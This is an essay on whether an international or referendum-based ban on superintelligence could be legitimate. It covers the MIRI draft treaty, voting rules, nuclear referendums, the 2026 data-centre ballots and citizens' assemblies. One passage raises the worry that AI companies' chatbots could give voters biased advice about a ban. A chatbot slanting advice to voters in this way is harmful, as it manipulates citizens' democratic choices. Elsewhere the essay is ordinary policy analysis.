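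As long as the Council has two members, both must agree to lift the ban. Suppose that after forty years, China's government and every other treaty member except the United States think superintelligence has become safe. The United States could still keep the ban in place by doing nothing. One country would then be deciding for everyone whether a rule adopted as a precaution should continue.

### The two-power objection

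One objection to this arrangement is that two powerful states could use a safety treaty to make every other country permanently inferior in technology. They would decide who gets chips, which training methods are allowed and when the rules change. Together they have about 22% of the world's population, and only one of them holds competitive national elections.

Many governments remember a similar bargain. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five countries keep their nuclear weapons for the time being, while all other members promised never to acquire any. The five promised to negotiate towards disarmament, but more than fifty years later they all still have the weapons. India never joined because it considers the treaty discriminatory. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk by a co-author of the MIRI draft, lists the treaty among useful historical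 analogies and describes it as a way to let nuclear states keep their weapons while stopping the rest of the world from getting them.

The main reply is that a ban on superintelligence would also bind the two powers, so neither would have what the others must give up. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, another companion page to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a ban would withhold nothing of value, since no one knows how to control a superintelligence and whoever builds one dies with everybody else.

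Another reply is that smaller countries would fare worse without a ban. Forethought, a research organization, expects that American companies will probably build superintelligence and that the United States could then produce, say, 99% of the world's economic output, leaving even countries like Britain and Japan far behind. A treaty that stopped this would put weaker countries at a disadvantage, but a much smaller one than they would otherwise face. The United States would also give up its lead, as the drafters admit.

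These replies work for superintelligence, as long as the two powers obey their own rules, but they are weaker for less capable AI. By mid-2025, companies had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, most of them American or Chinese, and the agreement would let their owners keep running them. A Nigerian company could never train an equivalent model. It could use models that their developers have published, but modify them only within a strict limit. The technical body could also allow larger training runs for purposes such as medicine, and the Council appoints and can dismiss the head of that body. If the two powers trusted each other, they could approve exemptions for their own companies and veto them for others.

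The comparison with a world without a ban also doesn't settle the question of authority. A tenant may be better off under a lease that her neighbours negotiated for her, but she hasn't agreed to it. If the two powers want the other members to authorize the ban as well as obey it, they could let all members vote on amendments and leave only urgent technical changes to the Council. Scher and colleagues kept the Council small so that it could respond quickly, which is a good reason to let it tighten a computing threshold overnight, but not to let it decide alone whether a ban lasts for another generation.

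### Whether governments can consent for their people

The objection would lose some of its force if every country joined freely. But state consent gives a treaty democratic authority only if governments can speak for their people, and many can't. V-Dem, a research institute, counted 88 democracies and 91 autocracies in 2024, with about 72% of the world's people living in the autocracies. That share includes India, although India's voters do remove governments. Even without India, about 54% of the world's people live under rulers they cannot vote out.

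When an unelected government ratifies a ban, the ban is valid law in that country but, like an absolute monarch's decree, has no democratic mandate. Other governments have practical reasons to accept the signature, because they need someone to deal with and an unelected government can close a laboratory as well as an elected one can. Whether the government signs or refuses, its decision is little evidence of what its people want.

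Consent also counts for less when it is given under pressure. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if a state obtained it by threatening or using force in breach of the UN Charter. At the conference that wrote the Convention, nineteen developing countries proposed extending this rule to economic and political pressure. The conference condemned such pressure in a separate declaration but left the rule unchanged, so a treaty that a poor country signs to avoid sanctions is normally valid.

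Under the MIRI draft, a country that refused to sign but built nothing dangerous would face no legal threat of attack. But it would lose its supply of chips, and with it much of a modern economy, so its government could reasonably sign a ban it considered foolish. The signature would be valid but poor evidence that the country agreed with the ban.

Yudkowsky and Soares think pressure would rarely be necessary, because any government that understood the danger would want to join. They consider a leader who believes superintelligence has a 95% chance of bringing great power and a 5% chance of killing everyone, and who might therefore take the risk. They think he has misread the evidence and that an alliance of major powers could deter him, by war if necessary. If they are right, stopping him may be justified, but the justification would depend entirely on the danger being real and not on his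 consent. Estlund distrusts this step from "I know better" to "I am in charge."

Even if all governments were elected and free to refuse, a majority of them could still represent a minority of the world's people. Tuvalu, with fewer than 10,000 inhabitants, and India, with about 1.45 billion, each have one vote in the General Assembly. Two thirds of the UN's 193 members is 129, and the 129 least populous, up to and including Chile, have about 710 million people on the UN's 2024 estimates, just under 9% of the world's 8.16 billion. The seven most populous countries (India, China, the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil) contain just over half of humanity.

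A rule could require support from a majority of states that together contain a majority of the population. The European Union uses such a rule for much of its legislation, which needs the support of at least 55% of member states, containing at least 65% of the EU's population. The table compares a rule that requires two thirds of states with one that also requires those states to contain more than half of the world's people. The last row shows the treaty among 130 governments from the worked case at the start.

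| States in favour | Share of states | Share of people | Two thirds of states | Two thirds of states and most people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 129 least populous | 67% | 9% | Passes | Fails |
| The 7 most populous | 4% | 51% | Fails | Fails |
| All except India, China and the US | 98% | 60% | Passes | Passes |
| The 130 governments | 67% | 70% | Passes | Passes |

The double rule prevents a group of small states from imposing a ban on most of humanity, and a few very populous states from imposing one on everybody else. It would be clearly better than counting states alone. But the group of states in the third row passes easily without either of the countries that lead in AI, so wide agreement doesn't ensure that the ban would work.

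The rule also counts each country's whole population as agreeing with its government. China's vote would add 1.4 billion people to one side, whatever they thought. Counting only people with elected governments would leave out most of humanity, who are just as affected as everyone else.

EU members can outvote each other because each of them first accepted a treaty that allows it. No state has agreed that two thirds of the others may ban its AI industry. Until states do, a double majority like the EU's can show how widely governments support a ban, but it can't bind the governments that voted no. Every state would have to accept the voting rule before a majority vote could bind them all, and a country that expects to lose has a strong reason to refuse.

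### Standards other than consent

If state consent proves so little, another test might do better. The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed one in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). They reject state consent as sufficient for the reasons above, that many states do not represent their people and weak ones often have no real choice. They also think it is unrealistic to demand a global democracy, because the conditions for one don't exist. An institution could still have the right to rule, they argue, if it does well on several counts together:

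1. Democratic states continue to consent to it.
2. It does not persist in serious injustice, such as violating the most basic human rights.
3. It provides benefits that people would not otherwise get, at least compared with feasible alternatives.
4. It broadly keeps to its own procedures and stated aims.
5. It makes available the information that outsiders need to judge all this, and lets them contest and revise its goals.

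They do not treat the list as a set of strict requirements. An institution has a stronger claim the more of it it satisfies.

The MIRI draft would do very well on the third criterion if superintelligence is as dangerous as its drafters believe, and badly if it isn't. Many democracies might join, but their consent would hardly be ongoing if leaving meant surrendering their chips. The draft can't be assessed on the fourth criterion until there is an institution to observe.

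The fifth seems the most troublesome for any ban of this kind. Buchanan and Keohane rely on independent experts and campaign groups to check what an institution claims. Under the draft, the technical body would pass everything it learns to the American and Chinese governments, while its head would decide what the public needs to know. The draft would also forbid the research that gives outsiders the expertise to check the body's claims. A ban could reduce this problem by funding independent safety research and publishing the results, though some results might help people build what the ban forbids.

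Eva Erman and Markus Furendal, political theorists in Stockholm, put more weight on procedure. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2022), they argue that discussions of AI governance focus on avoiding bad outcomes and achieving good ones, and overlook how people make the decisions. They hold that legitimate global governance of AI needs at least a democratic minimum, and that much existing governance falls short of it. In their view, a body that carries out a policy under delegated authority needs less public participation than one that chooses the policy.

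On this view, MIRI's technical body might reasonably set computing thresholds without a vote, provided that whoever gave it the task had democratic authority. The Executive Council, by contrast, decides whether humanity may build superintelligence at all, so it would not be enough to show that the Council decided well.

The two accounts could lead to different judgments of an effective ban run by the United States and China. Buchanan and Keohane might accept it for a time as the best institution available, if it shared information and allowed revision. Erman and Furendal would have to call it illegitimate, even if it saved everyone's life. But legitimacy is only one reason to obey, and people may have excellent reasons to respect a ban that its makers had no right to impose. Over a few dangerous years, results could plausibly matter more than procedure. The procedural demand is harder to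 set aside for a ban without an end date, because there is time to meet it.

### Recommendations, orders and consensus

The United Nations has already dealt with proposals to forbid a technology everywhere, and its rules have led to very different results.

In 2001 France and Germany proposed a treaty against cloning human beings. Hardly any government wanted to allow cloned babies, but the United States and others also wanted to ban cloning embryos for medical research, and Britain, among others, did not. Governments could not agree on a treaty, so in March 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration calling on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning that are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. The vote was 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions, and 36 of the 191 members did not vote.

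The declaration won 71% of the votes for or against, but only 44% of the members voted for it. China and India, with more than a third of humanity, voted no. The declaration was also only a recommendation, like nearly everything the Assembly adopts for its members, and Britain said it would carry on with its research. Nearly all the governments agreed on a narrow ban, but they ended up without a binding one because some insisted on a broader ban. The same could happen with superintelligence if campaigners insist on also banning precursors that many governments want to keep.

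The Security Council, unlike the General Assembly, can impose legal obligations on all member states. In April 2004, after the discovery that the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had been selling nuclear technology, it adopted resolution 1540, which requires all states to pass laws that stop private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The Council's fifteen members voted unanimously, but they governed only about two fifths of the world's people, and the other 176 member states had no vote. Pakistan, one of the fifteen, voted in favour despite having objected that a body of that size was not representative enough to make law for the world.

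The Council could use the same power to ban superintelligence if it decided that building it threatened international peace. The resolution would need nine votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. It would legally bind every UN member, because all members accepted the Council's authority when they joined. But most joined to prevent wars, decades before anyone could have expected the Council to regulate a civilian industry. Resolution 1540 was easier to accept than a superintelligence ban would be, because most states had already renounced some or all of these weapons by treaty, and because it was aimed at smugglers and terrorists rather than large companies.

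A ban from the Security Council would be unusually hard to end. If the resolution had no expiry date, lifting it would take another resolution, which any permanent member could veto, just as it could have vetoed the ban itself. A single permanent member could therefore keep the ban in place even if every other member wanted to lift it. Giving the resolution an end date would prevent this.

The talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control, failed under a third rule, consensus among the 128 member countries of a weapons convention. When the members met in Geneva in November 2026, seven countries proposed to begin negotiating binding rules. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, the members agreed only to spend two more years working on a possible accord. Campaigners said that most countries supported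 work towards a treaty and that Russia and the United States had blocked stronger language.

Consensus protects each state from obligations it does not want, but it also lets one government stop the others from starting to negotiate. Without an agreement in Geneva, armies may keep developing the weapons. Countries that want a ban can leave such a forum and write their own treaty, as they did with landmines in 1997. More than 150 countries belong to the landmine treaty. The United States, Russia and China do not, but the treaty has probably still saved many lives, because each country that gives up its landmines makes some people safer. A superintelligence treaty without the main developers would do much less, since a single laboratory outside the treaty could build the banned system.

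### What the Bridgetown summit asked for

On 23 November 2026, shortly after the Geneva talks, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Barbadian Prime Minister Mia Mottley held an AI safety summit in Bridgetown. Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a "globally inclusive and principles-based" framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, as quoted in Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. The framework would include shared approaches to testing, clear standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models and help for countries that cannot manage this alone, according to Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*.

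None of this would forbid anyone to build superintelligence. Guterres said the aim was "not to stop innovation" but to make sure that our ability to manage the technology keeps up with it, as dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports. The framework might not be binding either. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, had said beforehand that it was neither a treaty nor a regulation, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. The closing declaration was a political appeal by the hosts, and there was no evidence of a commitment from Washington or Beijing, as Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* points out.

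To get from there to a permanent ban, governments would first have to agree on the framework, then decide that testing and transparency are not enough, and then negotiate, sign and ratify a treaty that forbids something the framework permits. The United States has so far resisted much smaller steps. In February 2026 it signed a voluntary declaration with 85 other countries at a summit in Delhi, but the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, said there that "we totally reject global governance of AI", as Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026) reports. That position could change, particularly after an accident, but until it does, a treaty that depends on American consent is a long way off.

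Guterres argued in Bridgetown that the UN has the legitimacy to lead because it is the only body where the whole world is represented. The UN does at least represent every government. He said that 111 of the countries at its first global dialogue on AI governance, in July, had never taken part in any discussion of AI before. Mottley said that small states often get no chance to contribute to rules that affect them. Small states would have the same complaint about a treaty that the United States and China drafted before offering it to others.

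When asked, she also said her government should have an off switch for foreign AI models in an emergency, and that this should be a condition of buying them. Barbados could authorize this by itself, since it needs nobody's consent to set terms for what it buys. But even if it refused every advanced AI system on the market, a superintelligence built in another country could still harm its people.

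## What a referendum, national or worldwide, would add

In a referendum, voters decide on the ban alone, so nobody has to guess from an election result whether they support it. For example, 100 voters could elect a party that promises a ban, higher pensions and a railway, even though they would reject the ban by 80 votes to 20 if they voted on it separately.

A referendum also counts every vote equally. Wyoming has fewer than 600,000 people and California about 39 million, but each has two senators to vote on the Sanders bill. In a national referendum, a voter in either state would have one vote. (The United States has never held one, and its Constitution provides no way to hold a binding one.)

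Politicians also find it harder to go against a popular vote than a statute. Most British MPs wanted to stay in the European Union in 2016, and that year's referendum was legally only advisory. But after 52% of voters chose to leave, the House of Commons voted 498 to 114 for a bill to begin leaving.

### Five votes on nuclear power

No country has held a referendum on superintelligence, but several have voted on whether to give up nuclear power, another technology whose opponents feared a catastrophe.

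| Vote | Question | Turnout | Result | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, 1978 | Should a law allowing nuclear power and the start-up of the Zwentendorf plant take effect? | 64% | 50.5% No | Banned by statute the same year, and by the constitution since 1999 |
| Sweden, 1980 | Which of three plans for phasing out nuclear power? | 76% | 39.1%, 38.7% and 18.9%, the rest blank | Six reactors still run, and the government wants more |
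| Italy, 1987 | Repeal three provisions that supported nuclear power? | 65% | 72% to 81% Yes | All plants closed by 1990 |
| Switzerland, 1990 | No permits for new plants for ten years? | 40% | 54.5% Yes | Ended in 2000; a new ban followed a vote in 2017 |
| Italy, 2011 | Repeal the law that allowed new plants? | 55% | 94% Yes | The government has sought to bring nuclear power back since 2025 |

None of these ballots offered a permanent ban. Austria came closest in practice, although its voters only refused to let a finished plant at Zwentendorf start up. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky supported the plant and hinted that he might resign if he lost, which made members of the opposition People's Party campaign harder against it, according to the House of Austrian History's page *1974–1978*. The ballot also combined two questions, since a voter could accept nuclear power and still think Zwentendorf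 was a bad place for it.

So the referendum did not isolate one question very well. A study the next year concluded that party loyalty had moved votes in both directions and that the result would have been about the same without it. It is hard to be sure of that, because the margin was 30,068 votes and a senior member of Kreisky's party chaired the society that published the study. But Kreisky stayed in office and won 51% of the vote in the May 1979 election, so evidently many people opposed his power plant but still supported him.

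Austria has kept to a decision by 50.5% of its voters for 48 years. Parliament passed the ban itself forty days after the referendum. Kreisky and the next government still explored ways to start the plant, and hdgö credits the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 with ending these plans. The owners had already agreed to liquidate the company in March 1985, according to the plant's own website, NPP Zwentendorf, which puts the total cost at 14 billion shillings, about €1 billion. In 1999 parliament put the ban in the constitution without another referendum. The *Bundesverfassungsgesetz für ein atomfreies Österreich* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 1999) forbids building a nuclear power plant or starting up an existing one. In a July 2025 debate recorded by the Austrian Parliament (2025), a People's Party member said that the country had been against nuclear power ever since it stopped Zwentendorf.

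Sweden's vote was much easier to disown. All three options promised a phase-out, so people who wanted to keep nuclear power had no option to vote for. The first two options had almost the same text on the front of the ballot, and both allowed up to twelve reactors in the meantime, twice as many as were running. The second option, which added public ownership and energy saving on the back, won with 39% of the vote. Parliament then decided to close every reactor by 2010. That year it voted 174 to 172 to let companies replace old reactors with new ones.

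In 1987 Italians voted to repeal rules on where to build nuclear plants, on payments to nearby towns and on the state electricity company's projects abroad. The ballot had no question on whether Italy should have nuclear power, but the government took the result as a rejection of it and closed the plants. When a later government tried to build new ones, voters stopped it in June 2011, three months after the Fukushima accident. About half of all registered voters voted Yes, a much larger share than in Switzerland or Austria. Even so, Giorgia Meloni's government sent parliament a bill in 2025 to bring nuclear power back, arguing that the earlier votes concerned older kinds of reactor.

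A government that wanted to lift a ban on superintelligence could argue that voters had banned an older and less safe kind. An Italian ruling gives this argument some support. In 2012 Italy's Constitutional Court struck down a decree that restored rules on local public services which voters had repealed only a year earlier, because nothing relevant had changed in between. The ruling implies that lawmakers may return to a question once something relevant has changed.

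On the same day in 1990, Swiss voters accepted a ten-year pause on new nuclear plants by 946,077 votes to 789,209 and rejected a gradual phase-out of nuclear power by 915,739 to 816,289, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Arrêté du Conseil fédéral constatant le résultat de la votation populaire* (1991). At least 129,788 people therefore voted for the pause but not for the phase-out. Menzi reports in *Denkpause statt Sofortausstieg* (2010) that supporters of the pause mainly cited the risks of nuclear power and the wish for ten years to think while researchers worked on alternatives.

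Swiss voters rejected another ten-year pause in 2003. In 2017, 58.2% approved an energy law that banned new nuclear plants with no end date (News.at, *Schweizer Parlament hebt AKW-Neubauverbot auf*, 2026). Nine years later, parliament voted to lift the ban to keep the nuclear option open (Swissinfo, *Swiss parliament reopens door to nuclear power*). Opponents then handed in more than 131,800 signatures to force a referendum, so voters will probably decide whether the ban ends (Le News, *Swiss parties submit referendum to preserve ban on new nuclear power plants*, 2026).

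This seems a better model for superintelligence than the other four votes. Parliament can reconsider a voter-approved ban when the evidence changes, but if enough citizens object, it cannot repeal the ban without another referendum.

### Ireland in 1983 and 2018

Abortion was already a crime in Ireland in 1983, under an 1861 law. Campaigners feared that a court or a later parliament would allow it, so they asked for a constitutional amendment, which only another referendum could undo. The amendment recognized an equal right to life of the unborn and the mother. It passed on 7 September with 66.9% of the vote on a turnout of 53.7%. On 25 May 2018, after a citizens' assembly had recommended change, 66.4% voted to repeal it on a turnout of 64.1%.

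For 35 years after the 1983 referendum, no Irish government could legalize abortion generally without going back to the voters, even when it might have had the votes in parliament. This kind of entrenchment is less restrictive than a supermajority rule, because a simple majority of voters could repeal the ban, just as a simple majority had adopted it. But Irish citizens cannot call a referendum themselves, so they had to wait until a government and parliament were willing to hold one. By then, many of those who had voted in 1983 were dead.

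The vote left judges to decide what the ban meant. In 1992 the Supreme Court considered the case of a suicidal 14-year-old who was pregnant after a rape. It held that the amendment allowed an abortion if there was a real and substantial risk to the mother's life, including from suicide. Many of the amendment's supporters had not wanted to allow this. Governments asked voters to remove suicide as a ground in 1992 and 2002, and lost both times. Under a constitutional ban on superintelligence, judges would similarly have to decide what "essentially all cognitive tasks" means for systems that nobody had imagined when people voted.

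Neither vote settled whether abortion should be legal. Two almost identical majorities gave opposite answers, and both had the authority to. The second vote showed that the first vote's mandate had ended, not that it had never existed. It also could not undo what had happened to women under the ban, just as a later vote to restore the ban could not undo abortions that took place without it. A worldwide majority for banning superintelligence would have the same limits. It could authorize the ban for as long as people were free to vote again, but it would not be evidence that people in 2060 should still accept the ban.

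### The data-centre votes of November 2026

On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres and chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Over the whole year, 46 of 47 decided measures went the same way, by Ballotpedia's count in Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026). Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that, overall, 77% of voters rejected data-centre development.

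These votes on data centres are weak evidence of support for a ban on superintelligence. Many of the measures apply only to large sites, often those that use more than 25 megawatts, or last only about 180 days. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) names electricity costs, land use and local control as the main concerns. An organizer in Florida told Mother Jones that people almost always brought up utility bills and data centres when he knocked on their doors.

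People's votes on a local data centre don't necessarily reflect their views on AI. Someone who hopes AI will cure cancer can still vote against a noisy data centre at the end of her road, since the company can build it elsewhere, while a neighbour who fears superintelligence can vote for it because it will pay local taxes. Mother Jones reports that in a national poll the day after the election, more than half of voters said they had considered AI and data centres a major or crucial factor. That suggests people care about the subject, but the poll combined AI with data centres, and voters may judge the two differently.

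The votes do show that people are willing to decide such matters directly. Citizens rather than officials introduced more than half of the measures. In Kansas, voters imposed a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can lift it early, as The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) reports. This combination of an end date and protection against a council changing its mind might also suit a ban on superintelligence.

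### A worldwide vote

Nobody has ever held a worldwide referendum. Some writers on AI safety want one before anyone builds superintelligence, with a moratorium until then. The largest votes so far are Indian general elections. In 2024 India had about 970 million registered voters, and about 642 million of them voted, in seven stages over six weeks. The election used more than a million polling stations and some 15 million officials and security personnel. The world has roughly 5.8 billion adults, six times the number of registered voters in India, so a worldwide vote on the Indian pattern would need about six million polling stations and 90 million staff.

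A worldwide referendum is more feasible than it sounds, because most countries already run elections and could add a ballot paper. It would be harder in countries that are at war or lack a usable electoral register. Eritrea, for instance, has not held a national election since independence in 1993.

The UN General Assembly could recommend a worldwide referendum on superintelligence but could not oblige any government to hold one. The UN organized East Timor's 1999 vote on independence, but only after Indonesia, which controlled the territory, had agreed.

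A referendum would also have to settle who may vote. Most countries set the voting age at 18, but Austria's was 19 in 1978 and is now 16. The world has more than 250 million people aged 16 and 17, who would live under a permanent ban for longer than nearly all other voters. Refugees and stateless people would also need a place to vote, or the referendum would leave out people whom every theory of affected interests includes.

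Votes from countries without free debate are a more serious problem. In October 2002 Iraq's government announced that all 11.4 million eligible voters had taken part in a referendum on Saddam Hussein's presidency and had all voted for him. Suppose the government of a country with 1.1 billion adults, about as many as China has, reports 99% turnout and 98% support for a ban, while turnout in the rest of the world is 40%. The ban would then win worldwide even if only 23% of voters elsewhere supported it.

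Excluding countries without free votes would punish their people for their rulers' conduct. It might be best to let everyone vote, have observers judge whether each country's campaign and count were free, and publish separate totals for free and unfree votes. A ban that lost among the free votes should not count as having a worldwide mandate, whatever the overall total. If it won among them, the result would still be weak evidence of what people in the other countries wanted, but unfree votes would not have decided it.

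The organizers would also have to decide whether to count people, countries or both. Switzerland requires a majority of both voters and cantons to amend its constitution. Its nuclear pause met that requirement, winning 19½ of the 23 cantonal votes. A 2020 proposal to make Swiss companies liable for harm abroad won 50.7% of the vote but failed because most cantons rejected it. On a world scale, such a rule would have the same merits as a double majority of governments, but it would not give a country that voted No by nine to one a reason to obey.

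A worldwide referendum could avoid letting a foreign majority overrule any country if all countries voted on the same day but each result bound only that country's government. Brazil, for example, would have to sign a treaty containing the ban if Brazilians voted Yes, and could not sign one if they voted No. A government whose voters approved the ban would have a stronger mandate to ratify it than governments usually have for a treaty. The drawback is that a single country that voted No could host the laboratory that every other country wanted to close.

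### What a turnout of 40% would mean

If 40% of the world's adults voted, or about 2.3 billion people, a bare majority would be 1.16 billion, or one adult in five. Opponents would call that a minority, but the Swiss paused their nuclear programme with the votes of 21.8% of the electorate, and few people thought the result illegitimate, since anyone who stayed at home could have voted.

Some countries require a minimum turnout to prevent such results. In 2008, 91% of those voting in Lithuania wanted to keep a nuclear plant open longer. They made up 42.9% of the electorate, about twice the Swiss share, but the vote was invalid because turnout was 48.4% and the law required half. A minimum turnout gives opponents a reason not to vote. If 45 voters in 100 support a ban and 20 oppose it, the opponents lose if they all vote, but they can block the ban by staying at home, because turnout is then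 only 45%.

Denmark avoids the problem for constitutional amendments by requiring Yes votes from at least 40% of the electorate, so that abstaining never helps opponents more than voting No. A worldwide vote with 40% turnout could meet that requirement only if everyone who voted chose Yes. A lower figure, such as 25%, might be more reasonable for a ban that voters can easily repeal.

Average turnout would also hide differences between countries. A turnout of 40% might mean that about 40% voted in every country, or that 80% voted in richer countries and hardly anyone in poorer ones. In the second case, calling the result the world's decision would be misleading. If armed men or a two-day walk to the polling station kept people from voting, their absence would not show that they were content to leave the decision to others.

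### Two versions of the question

Sweden's ballot shows how much depends on the options. A worldwide ballot would also need translating into hundreds of languages, some of which have no settled word for superintelligence. Suppose an independent commission drafts two questions:

1. "Should all countries forbid anyone to develop superintelligence, with no end date and no stated condition for lifting the ban?"
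2. "Should all countries forbid anyone to develop superintelligence until an international scientific panel finds that people can build it safely, and a majority votes to lift the ban in a second worldwide referendum?"

Both ballots use the same definition of superintelligence and explain that each country may still allow or forbid it after a No vote. Neither mentions extinction or cures. Both seem fair, though small differences in wording can change survey results, and presumably referendum results too.

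A Yes to the first question, but not to the second, gives governments a mandate to keep the ban after scientists agree that superintelligence is safe. The second question also specifies who decides whether the conditions hold, which the Statement on Superintelligence leaves open. The table shows how 100 voters might answer each question if it were the only one on the ballot.

| Voters' view | Number | Permanent ban | Conditional ban |
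|---|---|---|---|
| Want a permanent ban most, then a conditional one | 30 | Yes | Yes |
| Want a conditional ban most, then a permanent one | 22 | Yes | Yes |
| Want a conditional ban most, then no ban | 13 | No | Yes |
| Want no ban most, then a conditional one | 35 | No | No |
| Total voting Yes | | 52 | 65 |

Either ban would pass in a vote against no ban. If governments asked only about the permanent ban, they could truthfully say that 52% had voted for it. Yet 70 of the 100 voters prefer the conditional ban to the permanent one, and the ballot would give them no way to say so. Of those 70, 22 would vote for the permanent ban only because the alternative was no ban. If governments asked only about the conditional ban, they could not use its 65% support to justify a permanent one, because 13 of those 65 voters would rather have no ban than a permanent ban.

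A better ballot would first ask people whether they want a ban, and then which kind they would prefer if there is one. Swiss voters already get a tie-break question when a citizens' proposal to amend the constitution and parliament's alternative are on the same ballot. Here the second question would show that the permanent ban loses 70 votes to 30, and anyone who wanted to enact it anyway would have to explain why.

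### Uninformed voters and expensive campaigns

Critics of referendums say that most people know too little to decide such questions. The economist Anthony Downs explained in 1957 that one vote almost never changes the result, so a voter usually has little reason to spend weeks studying the subject. With billions of voters, there would be even less reason. Superintelligence is also harder to judge than a nuclear plant because nobody has seen one, whereas Austrians could visit Zwentendorf.

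Most legislators, like most voters, are not AI researchers, although legislators have staff and can question witnesses. The decision also depends on values as well as facts. People have to decide how much risk of death to accept for a given chance of new medicines, and a computer scientist has no special authority to decide that for a nurse. The 1990 Swiss result is some evidence that ordinary voters can tell a pause from a phase-out and choose between them for a sensible reason.

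This doesn't fully answer the objection, because people still need to know roughly how large the risk is to weigh it. But voters' ignorance is a better argument against making a ban permanent than against letting them vote. Voters who know little now may know more in ten years, and a conditional or renewable ban would let them use what they learn.

The side that spends most seems to win referendums less reliably than critics fear, at least when it wants to build something that frightens people. In the data-centre votes, technology companies and their allies lost nearly everywhere, although the campaign group Data Center Resistance estimates, as Mother Jones reports, that they outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1. The Austrian government and electricity industry also lost the Zwentendorf vote after filling newspapers with advertisements for the plant, which about 60% of voters had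 supported in polls before the campaign.

A worldwide campaign could be worse, because national limits on spending would be hard to enforce across borders and because AI companies own the chatbots that many people would ask for advice on how to vote. An independent body could test the chatbots' answers for bias and publish the results, much as election monitors already do with television coverage, but it would probably miss some bias.

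Fear can distort a vote as much as money can. Both Italian referendums on nuclear power followed a nuclear accident. Silvio Berlusconi's government tried to cancel the second by repealing the law that voters were being asked to strike down, hoping to return to nuclear power once people had calmed down, but the courts let the vote go ahead. Governments could guard against panic more honestly by setting the date of a referendum on superintelligence well in advance and holding a second vote later to confirm the result.

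## What a citizens' assembly would add

Few voters have much reason to study superintelligence before a referendum. A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lot who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Its members have more reason to learn the subject, because each casts one of only about a hundred votes. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments and other organizations have run over 1,000 assemblies and similar panels. None appears to have considered whether to prohibit superintelligence.

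### How an assembly works

An assembly on AI that met in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025 followed the usual steps. Its organizers describe them in *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), from the AI Center at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. The Federal Statistical Office drew 7,000 addresses at random. Of the people who received a letter, 734 answered a questionnaire, and 177 of those were willing and free to attend for four days.

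The organizers then picked 40 of the 177 volunteers by a weighted lottery, adjusting each person's chance of selection so that the group would resemble the population in age, sex, education and political outlook. Graduates, for example, made up 49% of the volunteers but 37.5% of the assembly.

The members spent much of the first weekend questioning speakers, including a professor and two members of parliament. They also talked in small groups with facilitators, who try to stop a few confident people from dominating. On the second weekend they chose five issues, drafted proposals, debated them together and voted where they disagreed. Their 20 proposals include a federal AI office, a tax on providers whose AI permanently destroys jobs, and a label for work made by humans. They wanted to limit AI's capacity to make decisions on its own. No proposal mentions superintelligence, although 63% of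 questionnaire respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable.

The fate of an assembly's recommendations depends on what the convenor has promised. The Swiss members had no promise that anyone would act on theirs. In 2019 Emmanuel Macron told a French climate convention of 150 citizens that he would pass on its proposals "without filter". He rejected three of the 149 straight away, and ministers and parliament weakened many others. In 2021 the convention's members graded the government's response 3.3 out of 10.

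### How closely a hundred people match a population

Suppose 55% of a population favour a ban and an organizer draws 100 people at random. On average 55 of them will favour it, but the number varies between draws, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.55 × 0.45), or about 5. The chance of a majority against the ban is about 13%, and the chance of a tie is about 5%. So even before the members hear any evidence, about 18% of such assemblies would have no majority for a ban that most people want.

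The table gives the chance that an assembly contains no majority for a ban, depending on its size.

| Support in the population | 40 members | 100 members | 1,000 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 46% | 27% |
| 55% | 32% | 18% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 13% | 3% | Almost zero |

A close vote in a small assembly is therefore weak evidence of what the population wants, while a lopsided vote is stronger evidence. If the public were evenly split, 60 or more of 100 members would favour a ban in only about 3% of draws. This is a decent reason, unrelated to protecting existing law, to want a larger majority from an assembly than from a referendum. If only 54 of 100 members favour a ban, the vote does not show what most people want, and nobody should report it as a public decision against a ban either.

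Who volunteers probably skews an assembly more than chance does. Only 2.5% of the people who got the Swiss letter offered to attend. Suppose 45% of a population favour a ban, but supporters are one and a half times as likely to volunteer as opponents. Then 55% of the volunteers favour it, and drawing more members from the same pool wouldn't remove the bias. Organizers can correct for this by asking about a ban in the first questionnaire and balancing the draw accordingly, but they can't correct for differences they didn't ask about.

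A random assembly can also miss small groups entirely. If 1% of people have a fatal illness that they hope superintelligence would cure, 37% of random assemblies of 100 would include none of them. If a worldwide assembly were that size, at least 93 of the UN's 193 member countries would have no one in it.

### Whether an assembly may decide for everyone

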